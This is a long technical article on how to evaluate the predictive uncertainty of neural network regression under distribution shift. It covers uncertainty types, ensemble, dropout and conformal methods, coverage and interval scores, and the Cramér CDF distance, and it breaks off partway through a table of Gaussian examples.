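# Evaluating the predictive uncertainty of neural networks under distribution shift: interval coverage, distance between distribution functions, and the continuous ranked probability score

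## How neural networks state uncertainty, and what distribution shift means

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the function's outputs match a collection of examples. In regression the output is a number, such as a temperature, a blood pressure, or the volume of a heart chamber. That number is nearly always somewhat wrong, and users often need to know how wrong it is likely to be. Uncertainty quantification adds this information to the output, as an interval or a whole probability distribution. The uncertainty estimate can also be wrong, so it needs testing like the prediction, and a test on data that resemble the training data may be a poor guide to how well the estimate holds on data that do not. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build a model and the data it is later applied to.

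### From one number to a distribution

Temperature forecasting will serve as a running example. In *Neural networks for post-processing ensemble weather forecasts*, Rasp and Lerch (2018) trained networks to predict the air temperature at 537 German weather stations 48 hours ahead, using the output of a physical weather simulation. For each station and day, the network returned the mean and standard deviation of a normal (Gaussian) distribution.

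Suppose the network predicts tomorrow morning's temperature as a normal distribution with mean 3 °C and standard deviation 2 °C. The point prediction is then 3 °C. A 95% prediction interval, which should contain the outcome with probability 95%, extends 1.96 standard deviations to either side, from −0.9 °C to 6.9 °C. The cumulative distribution function (CDF) of the predictive distribution, written F(t), is the probability that the temperature is at most t. Here F(0) is about 0.07, F(3) is 0.5 and F(5) is about 0.84. A fruit grower worried about frost can read a 7% risk from F(0), which neither the point prediction nor the interval gives. The chance of a temperature between 0 and 5 °C is 0.84 − 0.07, or 77%. The CDF also gives quantiles. The 0.9 quantile, for example, is the temperature that the outcome stays below with probability 90%, here 5.6 °C. The 95% interval runs from the 0.025 quantile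 to the 0.975 quantile.

The form in which a network states its uncertainty can be chosen separately from the network's design. Landry, Charantonis and Monteleoni (2024), in *Leveraging deterministic weather forecasts for in-situ probabilistic temperature predictions via deep learning*, fitted one network design to 1,066 North American stations with four kinds of output: a single value, the parameters of a normal distribution, 32 quantiles, and the 16 coefficients of a polynomial that describes the quantile function. A normal distribution suits temperature well, as Rasp and Lerch remark, but the right distribution is less obvious for wind or rain. *Improving the sharpness in neural network-based parametric post-processing of ensemble forecasts* (2026) lists truncated normal and log-normal distributions among the usual choices for wind speed, which cannot be negative.

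### Noise in the outcome and ignorance about the function

Most of the literature starts from the equation y = f(x) + ε, where f(x) is the true average outcome at input x and ε is random noise with mean zero and variance σ²(x), which may differ from one input to another. Even someone who knew f perfectly would miss y by ε, and this uncertainty is called aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about f itself. It arises because the network estimates f from a finite set of noisy examples, and because the estimate also depends on the random weights from which training started, as Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2022) point out in *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles*.

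*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with repeated ruler measurements of a table, which keep varying no matter how many are taken. Its example of epistemic uncertainty is an image classifier trained on one cat and a hundred dogs. The classifier fails on many cats, but training it on more pictures of cats improves it.

The division is less tidy than these examples suggest. Haynes, Lagerquist and colleagues (2023), in *Creating and evaluating uncertainty estimates with neural networks for environmental-science applications*, describe what happens when a forecaster adds new input variables without adding examples. Some of the scatter in y now has an explanation, so the supposedly irreducible noise shrinks, while ignorance about f is likely to grow because the richer relationship needs more data to pin down. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*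 (2026) makes the same point about the choice of model class. There is also uncertainty that fits neither box: *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some of it is not noise and yet survives any quantity of data from the setting where the model is in use, although a single observation of a different sort would remove it. (A thermometer with an unknown fixed offset gives the flavour. A million of its readings do not reveal the offset, and one comparison with a good thermometer does.)

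*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) reports a debate over the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic". Critics argue that two terms are too few to cover several concepts, and defenders reply that the distinction is sound relative to a stated modelling setup. The defenders' position is enough for regression. Once the inputs and the family of models are fixed, aleatoric uncertainty is the spread of y at a given x, and epistemic uncertainty is whatever remains unknown about f(x).

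### An interval for f(x) is not an interval for y

A Bayesian model assigns probabilities to possible functions, given the data. A 95% credible interval for f(x) holds 95% of the model's probability for the value of the function at x, and its width reflects epistemic uncertainty alone. A credible interval for y must make room for the noise as well. If the two parts are independent, their variances add:

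variance for y = variance for f(x) + variance of the noise.

If the standard deviation is 0.5 for f(x) and 1 for the noise, the variances are 0.25 and 1. Their sum, 1.25, is the variance of y, so the standard deviation of y is about 1.12 (not 1.5, since standard deviations do not add). If the distributions are normal, the 95% interval extends 0.98 to either side of the centre for f(x) and 2.19 for y.

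In this example, using the narrow interval for f(x) as an interval for y would contain only about 62% of outcomes, whereas an interval for y that left out the epistemic part and used only the noise would still contain about 92%. Coverage of outcomes can therefore look almost right when the estimate of epistemic uncertainty about f is badly wrong. *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?* (2021) shows by theory and simulation that good predictive uncertainty on a test set does not guarantee correct intervals for the function. More data narrow both intervals, but the one for y always stays wider because it includes the noise, as *Are you sure?* (2026) notes.

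Terminology varies between papers. Sluijterman and colleagues use "confidence interval" for f(x) and "prediction interval" for y, whereas Valdenegro-Toro uses "confidence interval" for y. Confidence intervals also differ from credible intervals. If we repeatedly collected fresh data, retrained the network and recomputed a 95% confidence interval, 95% of the resulting intervals should contain f(x). A 95% credible interval instead contains 95% of the probability under one model, given one data set. Sluijterman and colleagues observe that researchers commonly judge credible intervals by the repetition standard anyway. Doing so for f(x) requires simulated data, because the function that generated the data must be known, as Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)calibration*.

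### How the main methods produce a distribution

The simplest way for a network to state its uncertainty is through a Gaussian output head, a final layer that returns a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). Training usually minimises the negative log-likelihood, which for one example is log σ(x) + (y − μ(x))² / (2σ²(x)) plus a constant. The training data contain no labels for the variance, but for a given error the loss is lowest when σ equals the size of that error, so the network learns to predict large variances where its errors tend to be large.

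Quantile regression trains the network to output chosen quantiles directly, without assuming a normal distribution. The pinball loss for the quantile at level τ is τ times the size of the error when the outcome lies above the output and 1 − τ times the size of the error when it lies below. At τ = 0.95, an output that is too low incurs 19 times the loss of one that is too high by the same amount, so training pushes the output up until about 95% of outcomes fall below it. Separately estimated quantiles can cross, with the predicted 25th percentile above the 75th, and Landry and colleagues re-sort them when this happens.

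Other models generate samples. Haynes and colleagues describe a network whose final layer returns a fixed number of values, each a possible outcome. Diffusion models and similar generators take random noise as an extra input and return a different outcome on each draw. The share of samples at or below t estimates F(t), so with 50 samples the estimated CDF rises in steps of 0.02.

A single network of any of these designs, trained in the usual way, captures the noise but not the uncertainty about f. Deep ensembles are the most popular remedy. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) train several networks, five by default, each with a Gaussian head and its own random starting weights. The combined mean is the average of the means, and the combined variance is the average of the variances plus the variance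 of the means. If the means have a standard deviation of 0.5 and every network estimates a noise standard deviation of 1, the combined standard deviation is 1.12, as in the example above. However, the networks are all trained on the same data. Sluijterman and colleagues object that the variation between the networks therefore misses the part of epistemic uncertainty that comes from having only one finite sample.

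Monte Carlo dropout estimates epistemic uncertainty from the spread of many predictions by one network. Ordinary dropout switches off a random subset of neurons at each training step to prevent overfitting. Monte Carlo dropout also does this at prediction time, so the predictions differ from run to run. The method is easy to implement but often performs poorly. Haynes and colleagues knew of no application in atmospheric science where it beat another method.

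A variational Bayesian network replaces each weight with a probability distribution, usually a normal one with its own mean and variance. Bayes' rule defines the ideal distribution over the weights, but computing it is infeasible, so training searches a simpler family for the closest approximation. To make a prediction, the network runs many times, each time with newly drawn weights, and the outputs together form the predictive distribution. Valdenegro-Toro warns that this method doubles the number of parameters and that training can break down in large models.

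Neural networks are often compared with Gaussian processes, a different kind of model that places a probability distribution directly on functions. It does this with a kernel, which is a formula for how strongly the values of a function f at two inputs vary together. Conditioning on the training data gives an exact normal distribution for f(x) at every x, and adding the noise variance gives one for y. With common kernels, the uncertainty about f grows as x moves away from the training data, until it returns to its level before conditioning.

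Split conformal prediction works differently, since it wraps around a finished model and needs no probability model of the noise. The recipe, which Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, set out in its basic form, has four steps:

1. Divide the data into a training set and a calibration set.
2. Fit the network on the training set only.
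3. Compute the absolute error of the network on each calibration example and sort the errors by size.
4. For a new input, extend the interval to either side of the prediction by the error that stands at the desired rank.

For a 95% interval and n calibration examples, the half-width is normally the calibration error with rank 0.95(n + 1), rounded up, counting from the smallest. With 99 examples, this is the 95th smallest error. If that error is 4.1 °C, every forecast gets an interval of plus or minus 4.1 °C. The interval contains the outcome with probability at least 95%, on average over all inputs, if the calibration data and the new case are exchangeable. This means that shuffling their order would not change their joint distribution. The basic method gives every interval the same width and does not produce a full distribution.

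### Distribution shift and its kinds

These methods all learn from pairs (x, y), whose joint distribution factors as p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x). Distribution shift can change p(x), which is how often each input occurs, or p(y | x), which is the distribution of y given x.

Covariate shift is a change in p(x) while p(y | x) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Dark images, which were rare in training, are now common, but a pedestrian still has the same label.

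In concept shift, also called concept drift, the distribution of y given x changes, so the same input predicts different outputs. A cough pointed to a different set of likely illnesses in the spring of 2020 than it had a year before. Valdenegro-Toro classifies this case as label shift, but *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) reserves that name for a change in how often each y occurs while p(x | y) stays fixed, as when more people catch a flu whose symptoms haven't changed. Weather forecasters produce concept shift when they upgrade a simulation. The simulation that Landry and colleagues used for their forecasts went from a 25 km to a 15 km grid in July 2019, in the middle of their training period. After such an upgrade, a simulated 3 °C may correspond to different real temperatures than before. Concept shift is especially awkward for uncertainty estimates because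 the inputs may look just like those in the training data.

Extrapolation is the extreme case of covariate shift, in which x lies outside the range of the training data. Landry and colleagues trained on data from 2019 and 2020 and tested on 2021, when an exceptional cold wave struck Texas in February. Covariate shift within the training range leaves at least a few relevant examples to learn from, but outside that range there are none, so the output depends on the assumptions built into the model. Valdenegro-Toro shows this with a network trained on a sine curve between −π and π. Outside that interval, its predictions depart from the sine curve, and one can only hope that its stated uncertainty grows.

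Real cases often mix several kinds of distribution shift. Gustafsson and colleagues imagine a medical model trained at a large urban hospital in 2020 and used in 2023 on rural patients too. The mix of patients has changed, new equipment may have changed what a given image implies, and a few patients may be unlike anyone in the training set. Even if the model's intervals contained the true value 95% of the time in 2020, we can't tell from that record alone how often they will do so in 2023.

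Three measures are used to evaluate predicted intervals and distributions under distribution shift. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their intervals, and it is compared with the nominal coverage, the probability that the intervals were meant to have. The L2 CDF distance is the integral over t of the squared difference between the predictive CDF and the true one, so computing it requires knowing the true distribution. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is the same integral with the true CDF replaced by a step from 0 to 1 at the observed outcome, and lower is better.

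## Coverage: how often an interval contains its target

Coverage is the probability that an interval contains its target, and it depends on which quantities are allowed to vary. We write C(x) for the interval a method gives at input x. A new data set or training run would give a different interval at the same x.

Marginal coverage lets everything vary:

P( y ∈ C(x) ), over new training data, a new training run and a new pair (x, y).

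Pointwise coverage fixes the input at one value x₀ and lets the rest vary:

P( f(x₀) ∈ C(x₀) ), over new training data and a new training run.

If the target is an outcome at x₀ rather than f(x₀), the outcome varies too, and many authors then speak of conditional coverage.

Simultaneous coverage treats the intervals over a whole set of inputs as one band:

P( f(x) ∈ C(x) for every x in the set ), over new training data and a new training run.

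For simultaneous coverage, a band fails if it misses the target at any input. Suppose a band has 95% pointwise coverage at each of 100 inputs. Its simultaneous coverage is also 95% if the misses at all inputs occur in the same data sets, but only 0.6% if they are independent.

In *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?*, Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes illustrate the weakness of marginal coverage with a weatherman whose 90% intervals for the temperature are right on 90% of days overall. They may be right on 85% of winter days and 95% of summer days. He could also reach 90% by giving a single wrong number on three days a month and an interval of −100 to 100 °C on all the others. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) give a medical example in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, where a doctor's 95% intervals can be right for 95%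 of all patients but wrong for every patient under 25.

### Counting hits on a test set

Only a simulation can show the pointwise coverage of a credible interval for f(x), because the count takes a known function and many redrawn training sets. One trained network gives one interval at x, which either contains f(x) or doesn't. Outcomes, by contrast, are there to be counted in any test set:

1. Choose the nominal level, for example 95%.
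2. Compute the interval from l to u for each test input, without using the outcome.
3. Record a 1 if y lies between l and u, and a 0 otherwise.
4. Average these indicators over the n test cases.
5. Compute the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the nominal level if the aim is to check whether the intervals could be correct.

The average is usually called the prediction interval coverage probability, or PICP. Suppose that 183 of 200 temperatures fall inside their 95% intervals, so the observed coverage is 91.5%. The standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05/200), or 1.54 percentage points, which puts the result about 2.3 standard errors below the nominal 95%. If the intervals were correct, coverage this low or lower would occur in about 2.4% of such tests.

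The formula assumes that test cases are independent, but forecasts rarely are. If the 200 cases come from 20 stations on each of 10 days, an unexpected warm front can produce misses at many stations at once. If the indicators for two stations on the same day have a correlation of 0.2, the variance of the average grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8. The 200 forecasts are equivalent to about 42 independent ones, and the standard error rises to 3.4 points, so a shortfall of 3.5 points is unremarkable. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, note that such dependence often hinders formal tests of calibration, particularly when the forecasts come from many locations.

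### What a good count can hide

An interval from minus to plus infinity always contains its target. Errors at different inputs can also cancel, as they do for the weatherman. An interval can also have the right coverage even if both ends are too high or both too low. Take the forecast with mean 3 °C and standard deviation 2 °C, and assume that it is correct. The central 95% interval runs from −0.9 to 6.9 °C. The interval from −0.4 to 8.2 °C also contains 95% of outcomes, but 4.5% of outcomes fall below it and only 0.5% above, a difference that matters to a fruit grower. Similarly, a band around f(x) can always contain the true function even if its centre is consistently too high, as happens when the function always lies just inside the lower edge.

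The simplest supplement to coverage is the average width of the intervals. Gneiting and his co-authors ran a simulation in which nature draws a number μ from a standard normal distribution and then an outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster knows μ and states exactly this distribution. A climatological forecaster ignores μ and always states the long-run distribution, with mean 0 and variance 2. An "unfocused" forecaster mixes the correct distribution, half and half, with a copy shifted up or down by 1. The last one, named after the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, picks at random among three wrong distributions, of which one is too high, one too low and one too wide. Over 10,000 outcomes, their central 90% intervals did as follows:

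| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 |

The four forecasters have nearly the same coverage, but the ideal forecaster's intervals are the narrowest on average. Judging by width alone would favor a forecaster who states no uncertainty, so Gneiting and colleagues recommend making the distributions as sharp as possible subject to calibration. Where the noise varies from case to case, they also advise plotting the spread of the widths, because an average describes them poorly.

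Checking coverage at several levels catches errors that checking one level can miss. The same authors evaluated 5,136 two-hour-ahead forecasts of wind speed at a wind farm on the border of Oregon and Washington. The 90% intervals of a standard time-series model contained 90.4% of outcomes, but its 50% intervals contained 55.6%. The stated distribution had the wrong shape because it was too wide in the middle.

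The probability integral transform (PIT) shows coverage at all levels at once. The PIT value for a test case is the predictive CDF evaluated at the observed outcome. If the temperature in the example above is 0 °C, the PIT value is F(0), or 0.07. When outcomes are drawn from the predictive distributions, the PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their histogram is flat. The coverage of the central 90% intervals is the share of PIT values between 0.05 and 0.95. A U-shaped histogram means that too many outcomes fall in the tails, usually because the distributions are too narrow. A hump in the middle means that the distributions are too wide, and a slope suggests bias.

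A flat PIT histogram does not prove that forecasts are good. All four forecasters in the table produce one. For Hamill's forecaster, the cumulative frequencies of the PIT values stay within 0.0032 of those for a uniform distribution, although every forecast is wrong. Errors on different inputs can cancel in the histogram, as they can in marginal coverage, unless one draws separate histograms for separate groups of cases.

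### The interval score

The interval score, or Winkler score, combines width and misses in one number. For an interval from l to u with nominal coverage 1 − α, it is

(u − l) + (2/α)(l − y) if y < l, or (u − l) + (2/α)(y − u) if y > u,

and just the width u − l if the interval contains y. Lower is better. At the 95% level α is 0.05, so each degree by which the outcome misses the interval adds 40 to the score. The interval from −0.9 to 6.9 °C scores 7.8 if the temperature is 5 °C and 27.8 if it is 7.4 °C.

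With the factor 2/α, the interval with the lowest expected score runs from the true α/2 quantile to the true 1 − α/2 quantile. Raising the upper end u by a small amount d widens the interval and so adds d to the score, but it also subtracts (2/α)d when the outcome y is above u. These effects balance on average when y exceeds u with probability α/2, and the same argument holds at the lower end. Displacing the interval therefore raises its average score. In the temperature example, the central interval averages 9.4 and the displaced one 10.1, though both cover 95%.

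Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes compare two methods on normal data with mean 100 and standard deviation 5. The first estimates the mean well but underestimates the standard deviation by 10%. The second overestimates the mean by 5% and compensates with a larger standard deviation. Their average log-likelihoods are nearly equal, at −3.109 and −3.110, but their 68% intervals cover 57% and 67% of outcomes. The authors conclude that the method with the higher likelihood can have worse intervals. However, the second method's intervals are centred near 105 and are about 14 wide, when a correctly centred interval would only need a width of 10. With large samples, the expected interval score (lower is better) is about 15 for the first method and about 21 for the second. The method with the higher likelihood is therefore probably the better choice here for a user who wants useful intervals.

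The score also penalizes intervals that achieve coverage by being wide. *Reliable Risk Estimation with Kernel Mean Matching under Dependent Sampling* (2026) compares several 95% confidence intervals, including one from a worst-case bound. The worst-case interval always covered its target but scored above 10, while the best valid interval scored 0.276. A single infinite interval makes the average score infinite, so *Beyond Conformal Predictors* (2024) averages the score over finite intervals only and reports the fraction of infinite ones separately. Both numbers are needed, because a method could improve its average by returning infinite intervals for hard cases.

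The interval score can evaluate intervals for parameters as well as outcomes, provided the true values are known. *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* (2022) uses it to rank confidence intervals for an unknown proportion. Averaging the score over many levels, together with the error of the median, gives the weighted interval score, which *Comparing Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Biological Models* (2025) uses to evaluate whole distributions. This average approaches the CRPS as the number of levels grows.

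### The trouble with a single test set

Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes object to the common practice of judging a method by its PICP on one test set after a single training run. Their first example is a straight line with a little noise. They fitted the line to 25 points, computed textbook 80% prediction intervals, which are exactly right in this setting, and measured the PICP on 500 test points. Over 500 repetitions it ranged from 0.58 to 0.92. Most of this variation comes from the training sets, since the limited size of the test set contributes a standard error of less than 2 percentage points. With 25 training points, the estimate of the noise is sometimes much too small, which makes every interval from that fit too narrow.

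The problem is worse for f(x). Suppose that the true function is f(x) = ax and that a method gives perfect 95% confidence intervals for the slope a. Each interval for a gives an interval for f(x) at every x. If the interval for a contains the true slope, all of the intervals for f(x) contain their true values. Otherwise, all of them miss (except at x = 0). The share of function values covered on one data set is therefore 0 or 1 rather than 0.95.

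A hospital that has already trained its network needs to know how often that network's intervals will contain the true value, and a PICP from a large and representative test set estimates this. The same PICP is a poor guide to whether the training method would do as well on another data set. Staber and Da Veiga (2022) observed this gap with neural networks in *Benchmarking Bayesian neural networks and evaluation metrics for regression tasks*, where they drew 500 training sets for each simulated problem. One method, which samples weights by adding noise to the training steps, had marginal coverage far from the intended level, but on some training sets its PICP was close to that level by luck. They suggest retraining on resampled data when new data are not available.

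The alternative that Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes propose is to simulate:

1. Choose a known function and noise distribution.
2. Draw one set of test inputs and keep it for all methods.
3. Draw 100 training sets, and train and compute intervals on each.
4. At each test input, average the coverage over the 100 repetitions.
5. Summarise the results by the average width and by a Brier score, the mean squared difference between the coverage at each input and the nominal level.

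For prediction intervals, step 4 needs no simulated outcomes, because the known noise distribution gives the exact probability that the outcome falls between l and u. The Brier score equals the squared error of the average coverage plus the variance of coverage across inputs, so a method can't score well if its coverage is right only on average.

They compared a bootstrap ensemble of 50 networks trained on resampled data with a refined version of Monte Carlo dropout. In one test, the noise increased with distance from x = 0, but the bootstrap method assumed constant noise. Its PICP at the 90% level was on average slightly closer to 0.9 than dropout's, but its Brier score was ten times as high (0.011 against 0.0011). The square roots of these scores imply that coverage at a typical input was off by about 10 percentage points for the bootstrap and 3 for dropout, so choosing by PICP would have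 meant picking the wrong method.

Another test had few training points around x = 0. On one data set, dropout had a better PICP than the bootstrap at the 80% level (0.83 against 0.75) and also a better likelihood. But dropout's intervals for f(x) were narrowest around x = 0, where they should have widened because the data were sparse. The bootstrap's intervals did widen there.

Another simulation, designed to be closer to real problems, used a random forest fitted to Boston house prices as the true function and a second forest for the noise variance. For 80% intervals, the Brier scores for coverage of the function were 0.147 for the bootstrap and 0.15 for dropout, so coverage at a typical house was off by nearly 40 points, although the PICP was close to 0.8 in most simulations. It is uncertain how far such results carry over to real problems, because a forest's predictions change in steps,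 which may be harder for networks to fit than the real relationship. Splitting a very large real data set into 100 training sets avoids the need for an artificial true function, but it can only test intervals for y.

### Credible sets of Bayesian neural networks

In the benchmark by Staber and Da Veiga, coverage differed widely between methods even when test and training data came from the same distribution. On their simplest problem, they tried ten learning rates per method and recorded the marginal coverage closest to the 95% target. Deep ensembles reached 95% and Monte Carlo dropout reached 83% to 85%, depending on the dropout rate. SWAG, which fits a normal distribution to the weights visited late in training, reached only 20%, although its point predictions were as accurate as those of the ensembles. With the learning rate that gave the most accurate predictions, coverage fell to 88%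 for the ensembles and 3% for SWAG.

There is little theoretical assurance about the coverage of credible sets for f. Bieringer, Kasieczka and colleagues (2023), in *The surrogate Gibbs-posterior of a corrected stochastic MALA*, call coverage guarantees for Bayesian neural networks a "longstanding open problem", because the weights determine the function in a complicated way and many different weights give the same function. They prove a coverage result for networks with one hidden layer, but only for credible sets whose size is set by distances between weights rather than between predictions.

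Franssen and Szabó (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for nonparametric regression using Empirical Bayesian neural networks*, make the problem tractable by applying Bayesian inference only to the last layer. They train a network on half of the data, remove its last layer and keep the outputs of the layer below as fixed basis functions. They then put a normal prior on the weights of these basis functions and update it with the other half of the data, which gives a posterior distribution over functions. Their 95% credible set is the ball of all functions within a certain distance of the posterior mean. The distance is either the L2 norm of the difference, which is the square root of the integrated squared difference, or the supremum norm, which is the largest absolute difference at any x. A supremum-norm ball is a band of constant width around the posterior mean, so its coverage is simultaneous.

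The experiments used two known functions and sample sizes n from 1,000 to 50,000, with each experiment repeated 1,000 times. The plain 95% credible balls had coverage 0.0 in every setting. Multiplying the radius by √(log n), about 3.3 at n = 50,000, gave L2 coverage of 0.928 for one function and 0.003 for the other. Multiplying it by log n, about 10.8, gave 1.0 for both.

The radii explain the difference. For the harder function at n = 50,000, the average distance between the posterior mean and the truth was 75.7, in the paper's units, and the average radius was 19.7. Inflating the radius by a factor of 3.3 gives about 65, which is still less than the average distance. More data made the mismatch worse, because between 1,000 and 50,000 points the error fell by a factor of 2.9 while the radius fell by a factor of 4.6. One likely reason is that the posterior does not account for any error in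 the layers that stay fixed.

Coverage was harder to achieve in the supremum norm. With the √(log n) factor, coverage for the easier function dropped from 0.779 at n = 1,000 to 0.081 at n = 50,000, and again only the log n factor was enough. The theorem that Franssen and Szabó prove for L2 balls requires a factor proportional to log³ n, which is over 1,200 at the largest sample size. This is much larger than the factor needed in the simulations, but a factor that was enough for these two functions may not be enough for others.

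*Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference* (Fortini, Petrone and colleagues, 2026) gives more favourable results for TabPFN, a transformer pretrained on a vast number of synthetic data sets. Given a new table of data, TabPFN returns an approximately Bayesian predictive distribution for y without further training. That distribution combines noise with ignorance. To isolate the ignorance, Fortini and colleagues feed in the data one row at a time and record the change Δₖ in a predicted probability at step k. Large changes after many rows indicate that much remains unknown. Under certain conditions, the true probability after n rows is approximately normally distributed around the current prediction, with variance V/n, where V is the average of k²Δₖ². The pointwise 95% band extends 1.96 standard deviations to either side of the prediction.

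The target of their bands is one value of the true CDF at each input, such as the probability that y is at most 0. They simulated data with ten input variables, drew 50 data sets for each setting and checked the bands at 100 inputs:

| Simulated data | n | Pointwise coverage | Width | Simultaneous coverage | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, constant noise | 200 | 0.97 | 0.39 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
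| | 500 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| | 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Linear, varying noise | 200 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| | 500 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| | 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Standardised Poisson counts | 200 | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| | 500 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.13 |
| | 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.18 |

With 50 data sets, the standard error of a coverage estimate is about 0.03 near the nominal level and at most 0.07. The shortfalls at n = 200 for the Poisson data are therefore too large to be explained by sampling error. A band that covers 87% of points can still miss at least one point in half of all data sets. At n = 1,000 the pointwise bands cover too often, which suggests that they are wider than necessary. The reported pointwise coverage is also an average over the 100 inputs, so overcoverage at some inputs can cancel undercoverage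 at others, as in a PICP. The authors acknowledge that the conditions behind the normal approximation have not been tested for TabPFN.

Width also matters when judging the rival methods. A more cautious variance estimate gave simultaneous coverage of 1.00 for the data with varying noise at n = 500, but its bands had an average width of 1.24 and so excluded almost nothing, since probabilities lie between 0 and 1. A sampling method from earlier work produced bands that were too narrow on the Poisson data. As n rose from 200 to 1,000, their width shrank almost to zero and their pointwise coverage fell from 0.30 to 0.07.

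### Why nobody can guarantee pointwise coverage without assumptions

Split conformal prediction guarantees marginal coverage for any distribution, provided that the data are exchangeable. Conditional coverage, which must hold at each x, is much harder to guarantee when inputs are continuous. Barber and colleagues restate a result by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman that if a method has conditional coverage of at least 95% under every possible distribution, its intervals have infinite expected length at almost every x. The training data almost never contain the exact value x, and without a smoothness assumption the outcomes there could be quite unlike those nearby, so only an unbounded interval can guarantee coverage.

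A weaker requirement is 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. A method meets it if it misses at most a share 0.05 × δ of all cases, because even if every miss falls in one group of size δ, the miss rate in that group is at most 5%. For groups of at least 10%, this means using 99.5% intervals instead of 95% ones. With normal errors, the intervals become 43% wider, and with heavy tails the increase can be far larger. Barber and her co-authors prove that no method can do essentially better than this in expected length if the guarantee must hold for all distributions and all groups. A conformal method also needs at least 199 calibration cases to give a finite 99.5% interval.

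The theorems rule out a guarantee without an assumption something like smoothness, but a network may well have good coverage at every x in a smooth problem. Restricting the groups also makes guarantees easier to obtain. Barber and her co-authors modify split conformal prediction to give coverage within groups of similar patients, defined by distance, but not within arbitrary groups of dissimilar patients. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists further compromises, including approximate guarantees that assume a particular form for the error distribution.

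*Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) shows that covering the median of y at a given x, without assumptions about the distribution, is as hard as predicting y itself. An interval that misses the median misses the outcome at least half of the time, so a 97.5% prediction interval contains the median with probability at least 95%. The paper's lower bounds show that no method can do fundamentally better without such assumptions. If a credible interval for the function value f(x) is much narrower than a prediction interval, the extra precision comes from the model's assumptions about f and the noise.

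## The L2 distance between the estimated and the true distribution function

The L2 CDF distance measures how far a predictive distribution lies from the true distribution of the outcome. We write F(t | x) for the predictive CDF at input x and G(t | x) for the true one. The distance at x is

d(x) = ∫ (F(t | x) − G(t | x))² dt,

where t runs over all possible outcomes. At a single threshold t, the difference F − G is the error in one stated probability. In the temperature example, the difference at t = 0 is the error in the frost risk. Squaring keeps overestimates and underestimates from cancelling, and the integral adds up the squared errors at all thresholds. The distance is zero only if the two distributions agree, so an error of location, spread or shape always makes it positive, even if one particular interval happens to have the right coverage.

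The distance for a test set is the average of d(x) over its inputs. Errors at different inputs can cancel in marginal coverage but not in this average. The ideal, unfocused and climatological forecasters in Gneiting et al. all had 90% intervals with coverage close to 90%, but their average L2 CDF distances are 0, 0.068 and 0.234.

The average also depends on how often each input occurs. Suppose d(x) is 0.01 at familiar inputs and 0.27 at unfamiliar ones. If 5% of inputs are unfamiliar, the average is 0.023. If covariate shift raises their share to 50%, the average rises to 0.14, although neither the model nor the distribution of y given x has changed.

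### Units, a second form and other names

Probabilities have no unit, so the distance has the unit of t, such as °C. Stretching both distributions by a factor of 2 doubles the distance. An average over many weather stations therefore gives more weight to stations with variable weather, unless the analyst first rescales the temperatures.

The distance can also be written without CDFs:

d = E|X − Y| − 0.5 E|X − X′| − 0.5 E|Y − Y′|,

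where X and X′ are independent draws from the predictive distribution, and Y and Y′ are independent draws from the true one. To see why, note that |X − Y| is the length of the stretch of thresholds that separate X from Y. A given t separates them with probability F(1 − G) + G(1 − F), so E|X − Y| is the integral of F + G − 2FG. By the same argument, 0.5 E|X − X′| is the integral of F − F², and 0.5 E|Y − Y′| is the integral of G − G². Subtracting leaves F² − 2FG + G², which is (F − G)². This form suits models that generate samples, because averages over pairs of samples estimate each term.

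Most authors call this quantity the Cramér distance. Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues (2017), in *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients*, note that its square root is a metric and that, in one dimension, the energy distance is exactly twice the Cramér distance. The energy distance also works for outcomes with several dimensions. The Cramér-von Mises distance usually weights the squared differences by one of the two distributions instead of integrating evenly over t, and this weighting removes the unit. Some papers also use that name for the unweighted version.

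### Two Gaussian examples

If the forecast is N(0, 1), where the second number is the variance, and the truth is N(1, 1), the forecast is too low by one standard deviation. If the truth is instead N(0, 4), the forecast's standard deviation is 1 when it should be 2. The table lists the CDFs at whole-number thresholds.

| t | Forecast F | Truth N(1, 1) | Squared difference | Truth N(0, 4) | Squared difference |
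|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.0000 | 0.023 | 0.0005 |
| −3 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.0000 | 0.067 | 0.0043 |
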